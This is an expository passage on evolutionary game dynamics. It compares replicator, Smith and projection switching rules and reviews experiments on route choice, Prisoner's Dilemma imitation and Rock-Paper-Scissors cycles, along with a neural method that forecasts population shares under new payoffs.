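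This example needs no cycling, but it depends on agents who copy without looking at their own payoff. If they switched only to strategies with higher payoffs, nobody would move from strategy 1 to strategy 2. For agents who do switch only to higher payoffs, Mertikopoulos and Viossat return to the hypnodisk game with a slightly worse twin. They prove that if the way agents find alternatives favours rare strategies, then for any level below one half there is a game in which the dominated strategy's long-run share stays above that level from most starting states.

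Favouring popular strategies can have an even stronger effect. Suppose each agent asks several people and considers only the strategy that most of them use. If the dominated twin starts out more common than the better one, it can take over almost the whole population, because agents rarely consider the better one. Favouring rare strategies instead brings the twins' shares closer together.

Another protocol connects the replicator and Smith dynamics. A driver asks $m$ colleagues, lists the different routes they use, picks one from the list at random and switches with a probability proportional to the gain. With one or two colleagues, each route's chance of being picked equals its share, which gives the replicator dynamic. With three, rarer routes are picked more often than their shares. If 90 per cent of drivers use one route and 10 per cent another, the rarer route's chance of being picked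 is 13.6 per cent. As $m$ grows, the list eventually includes every route in use, and the rule approaches Smith's. Even with three colleagues, the protocol no longer guarantees that dominated strategies are eliminated, although Mertikopoulos and Viossat report that in preliminary simulations with small $m$, these strategies do less well than under the Smith dynamic.

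## Inferring the switching rule from observed behaviour

A switching rule predicts how population shares change and how many agents move between each pair of strategies, and it includes an explanation of why they move. In route choice, traffic counts on each route are enough to test the predicted changes in shares. Testing the predicted flows requires following individual drivers from day to day, and even then their reasons for switching may remain unclear.

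### One path, several sets of flows

Suppose strategy 1 always pays 1, strategy 2 always pays 0, and 10,000 agents are evenly split between them. Under pairwise proportional imitation, 2,500 agents per unit of time move from strategy 2 to strategy 1, and none move back. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction with $K = 2$, 5,000 move to strategy 1 and 2,500 move back. The net flow is 2,500 under both rules, and their net flows are also equal to each other at every other state.

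| Protocol | Flow from 2 to 1 | Flow from 1 to 2 | Net flow | Switches per agent as $x_1$ rises from 0.01 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | $x_1x_2$ | 0 | $x_1x_2$ | 0.98 |
| Dissatisfaction, $K = 2$ | $2x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | 2.94 |
| Imitation of success, $K = 1$ | $2x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | 2.94 |

Someone who knew the shares at every moment couldn't tell the first rule from the other two. They could quickly tell them apart from a record of individual switches, because under the other two rules a third of all switches are to the worse strategy.

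Dissatisfaction and imitation of success produce identical flows in this game, so even a complete record of switches can't distinguish them unless payoffs change. Suppose strategy 1's payoff rises to 1.5 and the population is evenly split. Under dissatisfaction, users of strategy 1 leave less often, and the flow from strategy 1 to strategy 2 falls from 2,500 to 1,250. Under imitation of success, that flow stays at 2,500, but the flow to strategy 1 rises from 5,000 to 6,250. The net flow to strategy 1 is 3,750 under both rules.

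Gross flows also depend on which payoffs agents see. *Mean Dynamics* derives the replicator equation from pairwise proportional imitation both when agents compare average payoffs and when they compare the results of single matches. Luck in single matches causes extra switches in both directions, which cancel out in the strategy shares.

Researchers can also learn about people's reasons by studying the information they use. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends experiments that control what players can see or record what they ask to see. An imitator needs to look up other players' payoffs, but someone who judges only their own payoff does not.

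### Observations that separate the three weights

Shares alone can't identify the protocol, but they can help identify the weight, because the Smith, replicator and projection weights lead to different equations. Individual switches provide a more direct test. For each pair of strategies, the number of switches from $i$ to $j$, divided by the number of agents using $i$ and by the payoff gain, estimates the switch weight $a_{ij}$ if the weighted switching rule is correct.

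| Change in conditions | Smith | Replicator | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target strategy's share doubles | No effect on each user's switch rate | Rate doubles | No effect |
| The current strategy's share halves | No effect | No effect | Rate doubles |
| An unused strategy becomes the best | It gains users at once | It gains none | It gains users at once |
| The payoff gain doubles | Rate doubles | Rate doubles | Rate doubles |

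The last row tests whether switching is proportional to the gain, as all three rules assume. If it isn't, none of them is exactly right, whatever the weights are.

The first two rows require at least three strategies. With only two, the target's share rises exactly when the current strategy's share falls, so the two effects are hard to separate. If the current strategy's share falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the replicator weight rises by a factor of 1.5 and the projection weight doubles. An experimenter would have to measure the size of the response precisely to distinguish the two rules.

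Telling the three protocols apart also requires unequal shares. When all strategies are equally popular, the three weights differ only by a constant factor, which an experimenter would normally estimate from the data anyway. If agents adopt an unused strategy, they are not purely imitating, but they may still imitate nearly all the time. Estimating how often they compare strategies directly requires knowing how quickly the unused strategy spreads.

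### Choosing a route for 26 days

Ye, Xiao and Yang (2018) tested close counterparts of all three rules on the same data in *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment*. In the experiment, 268 people, mostly students at a Chinese university, used a phone app to choose one of three routes each day for 26 days. Every morning they saw the previous day's travel time on each route, and they could choose until nine in the evening. Those on the fastest route shared a reward that averaged one yuan each. The swings in traffic gradually shrank, and by the last day the routes were close to equilibrium.

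Ye and colleagues fitted several models to the net number of people who moved between each pair of routes. One uses Smith's flows, another the replicator's, and a third the interior projection flows, which depend only on the difference in travel time between the two routes. In simulations of the whole 26 days, none of the models reproduced the observed fluctuations, and the best-fitting paths of these three almost overlapped.

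The design partly explains the overlap, because each route carries a third of the participants at equilibrium, and the three weights are hardest to distinguish when the shares are equal. At those shares, with a time difference of 100 minutes, the fitted coefficients imply net flows of about 5.7 people a day under Smith's rule, 7.6 under the replicator rule and 7.5 under the projection rule. Equilibrium shares of, say, 70, 20 and 10 per cent would have made the weights easier to distinguish.

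The three models did better when predicting only the next day's changes. The fitted coefficient was positive in all three, with p-values below $10^{-8}$. But when Ye and colleagues weighted the observations to correct for uneven errors in the original models, the p-values rose to between 0.05 and 0.08.

In the next set of models, flows depended on powers of the time difference and of the number of people on each route. In every model, switching grew less than proportionally with the time saved, which counts against the proportional relationship shared by all three rules. The payment scheme may have contributed, since beating the other routes by 50 minutes earned no more than beating them by five. The experiment doesn't settle how switching depends on popularity, because the estimates differed between models. In Smith's form, the flow out of a route fell as the number of people on it rose,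 while in the replicator's form, flows rose with the numbers on the two routes.

Participants also had no need to imitate, because they saw the travel times on all three routes, whether or not anyone they knew had used them. A version in which they learned only the time of one randomly chosen participant would better test the replicator's rule.

Estimates from one network may not apply to another. *Day-to-day route choice in networks with different sets for choice* (2021) reports significantly different adjustment parameters for the same model on different experimental networks. People changed routes more often when they had more routes to choose from. Smith's rule with a fixed weight for each alternative predicts this if the extra routes offer gains, but a general tendency to experiment would also explain it.

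### Do people copy their neighbours?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, set out to measure imitation directly. They divided 400 German students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges were joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students chose to cooperate or defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma with all four neighbours at once. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10, while a defector facing a cooperator got €0.40 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, students saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten.

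In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62 per cent of decisions initially matched the rule of copying whoever had been most successful among oneself and one's neighbours. The share of decisions that didn't match fell by about 4 per cent per round. Students were also more likely to switch when the best-paid neighbour using the other strategy was further ahead of them. But even at equal payoffs, the curves that Traulsen and colleagues fitted still give cooperators a 53 per cent chance of switching and defectors a 31 per cent chance.

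The most informative cases are those in which all four neighbours had made the same choice as the student, because pure imitation of neighbours then predicts no switches. In these cases, cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time (in 45 cases), and defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time (in 1,400 cases).

Direct comparison doesn't explain these switches either. With these payoffs, defecting always earns €0.40 more per round than cooperating, however many neighbours cooperate. Smith's rule therefore predicts that cooperators switch to defection at a constant rate and that defectors never switch back. The nearly equal rates look more like experimentation, or like attempts to start cooperation with neighbours the students would meet again. Traulsen and colleagues treat the switches as random exploration and note that theoretical models usually include much less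 of it.

A reanalysis by Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, further weakened the evidence for imitation. About 75 per cent of decisions matched the choice of the most successful neighbour, but that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating. When the researchers shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, which removes any real imitation, the match rate was only slightly lower. The difference was statistically significant, so some imitation probably did occur.

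The reanalysis also found no significant difference between the groups with fixed and changing neighbours. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again, but those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. Under the replicator weight, we would expect the opposite from defectors, since cooperation had become more common around them.

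Dissatisfaction would fit both patterns, because students with more cooperating neighbours earned more and so had less reason to change. But other motives, such as reciprocating cooperation or exploiting it, would fit them too. For a given choice, the number of cooperating neighbours determines the student's payoff, so the experiment can't distinguish a response to payoffs from a response to other people's behaviour.

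Simulations fitted to the data reproduced the average level of cooperation well. In one simulation, players either copied their best neighbour or chose at random. As Grujić and colleagues point out, copying nearly always meant defecting, so the random choices alone determined the level of cooperation. A population that mostly defects and occasionally experiments would show the same level of cooperation over time without anyone imitating.

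*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares five imitation rules with two that can reintroduce strategies that have died out. It also requires a rule to reproduce what experiments have found for the whole population, that the network of contacts doesn't affect the final amount of cooperation. A rule that matches individual choices would still fail if it made cooperation depend on the network.

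### Rock-Paper-Scissors in continuous time

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant strategy, so it provides little evidence about cycling. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) reports 11 sessions with groups of eight students. In each three-minute period, a student's payoff depended on the average strategy of the population. The screen showed a triangle of all possible mixtures of the three strategies, coloured by their current payoffs, and students clicked on the mixture they wanted.

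The games had the same Nash equilibrium, with shares of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, but one was stable under standard learning models and the others were unstable. In some treatments, students could adjust continuously, either instantly or at a limited speed, taking ten seconds to move from one corner to another. In others, everyone revised together every nine seconds.

With continuous adjustment, play cycled in the predicted direction, and the cycles were consistently larger in the unstable games. Reversing the order in which the strategies beat one another reversed the direction of the cycles. But the cycles persisted even in the stable game. In one sample period of that game, the population went around the equilibrium about a dozen times, mostly within 0.1 of it but occasionally 0.2 or more away.

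These results don't favour any of the three weights. The stable game is strictly contractive, so the Smith, replicator and projection dynamics all converge to its equilibrium from interior states. In the unstable games, all three move away from the equilibrium. They therefore predict the larger cycles seen in those games, but not the persistent cycles seen in the stable game. Random choices could keep a population of only eight players moving, and Cason and colleagues show that large adjustment steps can also sustain cycles.

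They compared the data with the best response dynamic, which suits their display because students could see the payoff of every mixture and didn't need to learn from others. In the slow treatment, the software also moved each student's strategy towards the chosen target at a constant speed, so the path is smooth partly because of the software.

Studies disagree on whether the groups that revised together also cycled. Cason and colleagues found weak cycles or none in those treatments, in line with earlier experiments. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) reports significant cycles in all of those treatments after searching the whole space of strategies and correcting two mathematical mistakes in Cason and colleagues' method of counting cycles. Whether a path is described as cyclic can thus depend on the statistic used to detect cycles.

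### Predicting responses to new payoffs

A platform or road authority may care more about how shares will respond to a new reward or toll than about why people switch. Wang and colleagues designed their method to predict this response, using the gain-minus-cost model with a cost estimated under earlier payoffs.

In the interior, every dynamic of this kind has the form

$$\dot x = B(x)\,F(x),$$

where $B(x)$ is a symmetric matrix whose rows sum to zero. Its off-diagonal entries are minus the symmetric flow weights, so they are $-x_ix_j$ for the replicator dynamic and $-1/n$ for the projection dynamic. A neural network takes the population state as its input and produces the matrix. Training adjusts the network until the predicted motion matches the change between successive observations as closely as possible.

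To forecast behaviour under new payoffs, one substitutes them into $F(x)$ and keeps $B(x)$ unchanged, since payoffs enter only through $F(x)$. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real population has a fixed $B(x)$, the forecast error over one short step of length $\delta$ is at most a constant times $\delta^2$. The constant is larger when the earlier payoffs contain little information about the payoff differences that matter under the new ones.

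The first tests used simulated populations playing cyclic games like Rock-Paper-Scissors and congestion games on a small network, with three or four strategies. The simulated agents followed the replicator dynamic, the projection dynamic or exponential weights in discrete time. The six baselines were SINDy, which searches for a simple equation; SIAR, which fits polynomial equations under constraints from the game; and four neural-network models. All received the same payoff information. The table shows errors in population shares over whole 20-step paths, under payoffs not used in training.

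| Three-strategy game | Agents' behaviour | Wang and colleagues' method | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | Replicator | 0.021 | 0.141 |
| Cyclic | Projection | 0.137 | 0.355 |
| Cyclic | Exponential weights | 0.030 | 0.263 |
| Congestion | Replicator | 0.0058 | 0.0207 |
| Congestion | Projection | 0.00015 | 0.0324 |
| Congestion | Exponential weights | 0.0094 | 0.0279 |

A close fit to past paths did not reliably indicate accuracy under new payoffs. In the cyclic game with replicator agents, SINDy's error was only 0.00004 under the payoffs used for training, about a hundredth of the new method's, but rose to 0.404 under the new payoffs. Its equation described the observed motion almost perfectly but did not correctly separate the effect of payoffs from the effect of shares.

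The Smith dynamic is not among the tests, and the method can't represent it in general. With $B(x)$ fixed, reversing every payoff exactly reverses the predicted motion. The three-strategy cyclic test relies on this property, because its only new game is Rock-Paper-Scissors with every win turned into a loss. At shares of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, a Smith population playing the usual game moves at $(-0.18, 0.3, -0.12)$. A model of this form that had learned this motion perfectly would predict $(0.18, -0.3, 0.12)$ for the reversed game. The Smith population would actually move at $(0.07, -0.27, 0.20)$, so Scissors would grow almost three times as fast as Rock, whereas the model predicts slower growth for Scissors than for Rock. Reversing payoffs at the same state would therefore be a good experimental test of Smith's rule against the other two, and it would need only data on population shares.

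Wang and colleagues tested the method on populations whose response matrix changes with the game. In four-strategy cyclic games, a moderate change raised the method's error from 0.017 to 0.19, which was still the lowest of all the methods, but SIAR did better under stronger changes. These populations still responded linearly to payoffs within each game, whereas a Smith population's response changes whenever the payoff ranking does.

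The method also assumes that every strategy always has some users, and the proofs require each strategy's share to stay a fixed distance above zero. The method therefore can't use one of the clearest differences between the replicator dynamic and the other two, which is whether people adopt a strategy that nobody uses. The model also excludes the jump in the projection dynamic when a strategy dies out.

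Wang and colleagues tested their models on real data, using daily lists of trending YouTube videos from ten countries over 122 dates. The population state was the distribution of these videos over 15 content categories. The data contain no direct payoffs, so they based each category's payoff on the median logarithm of its videos' view counts, relative to the other categories. They trained the models on three to nine countries and used them to predict the rest.

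The new method had the lowest error for every number of training countries. With nine countries, its average error for the next day's shares was 0.068, compared with 0.085 for the best baseline. Over 81 days of continuous prediction, the errors were 0.238 and 0.330. The comparison doesn't include a forecast that tomorrow's shares will equal today's, which can be hard to beat when lists change slowly.

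It is also unclear whether these shares reflect creators changing strategy. A category can gain trending videos because viewers' interests shift or because YouTube selects different videos, even if every creator keeps making the same kind of video. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't track creators' strategy revisions. The results are evidence that the method can forecast shares in a new country, but they contain no information about gross flows or why creators would switch.
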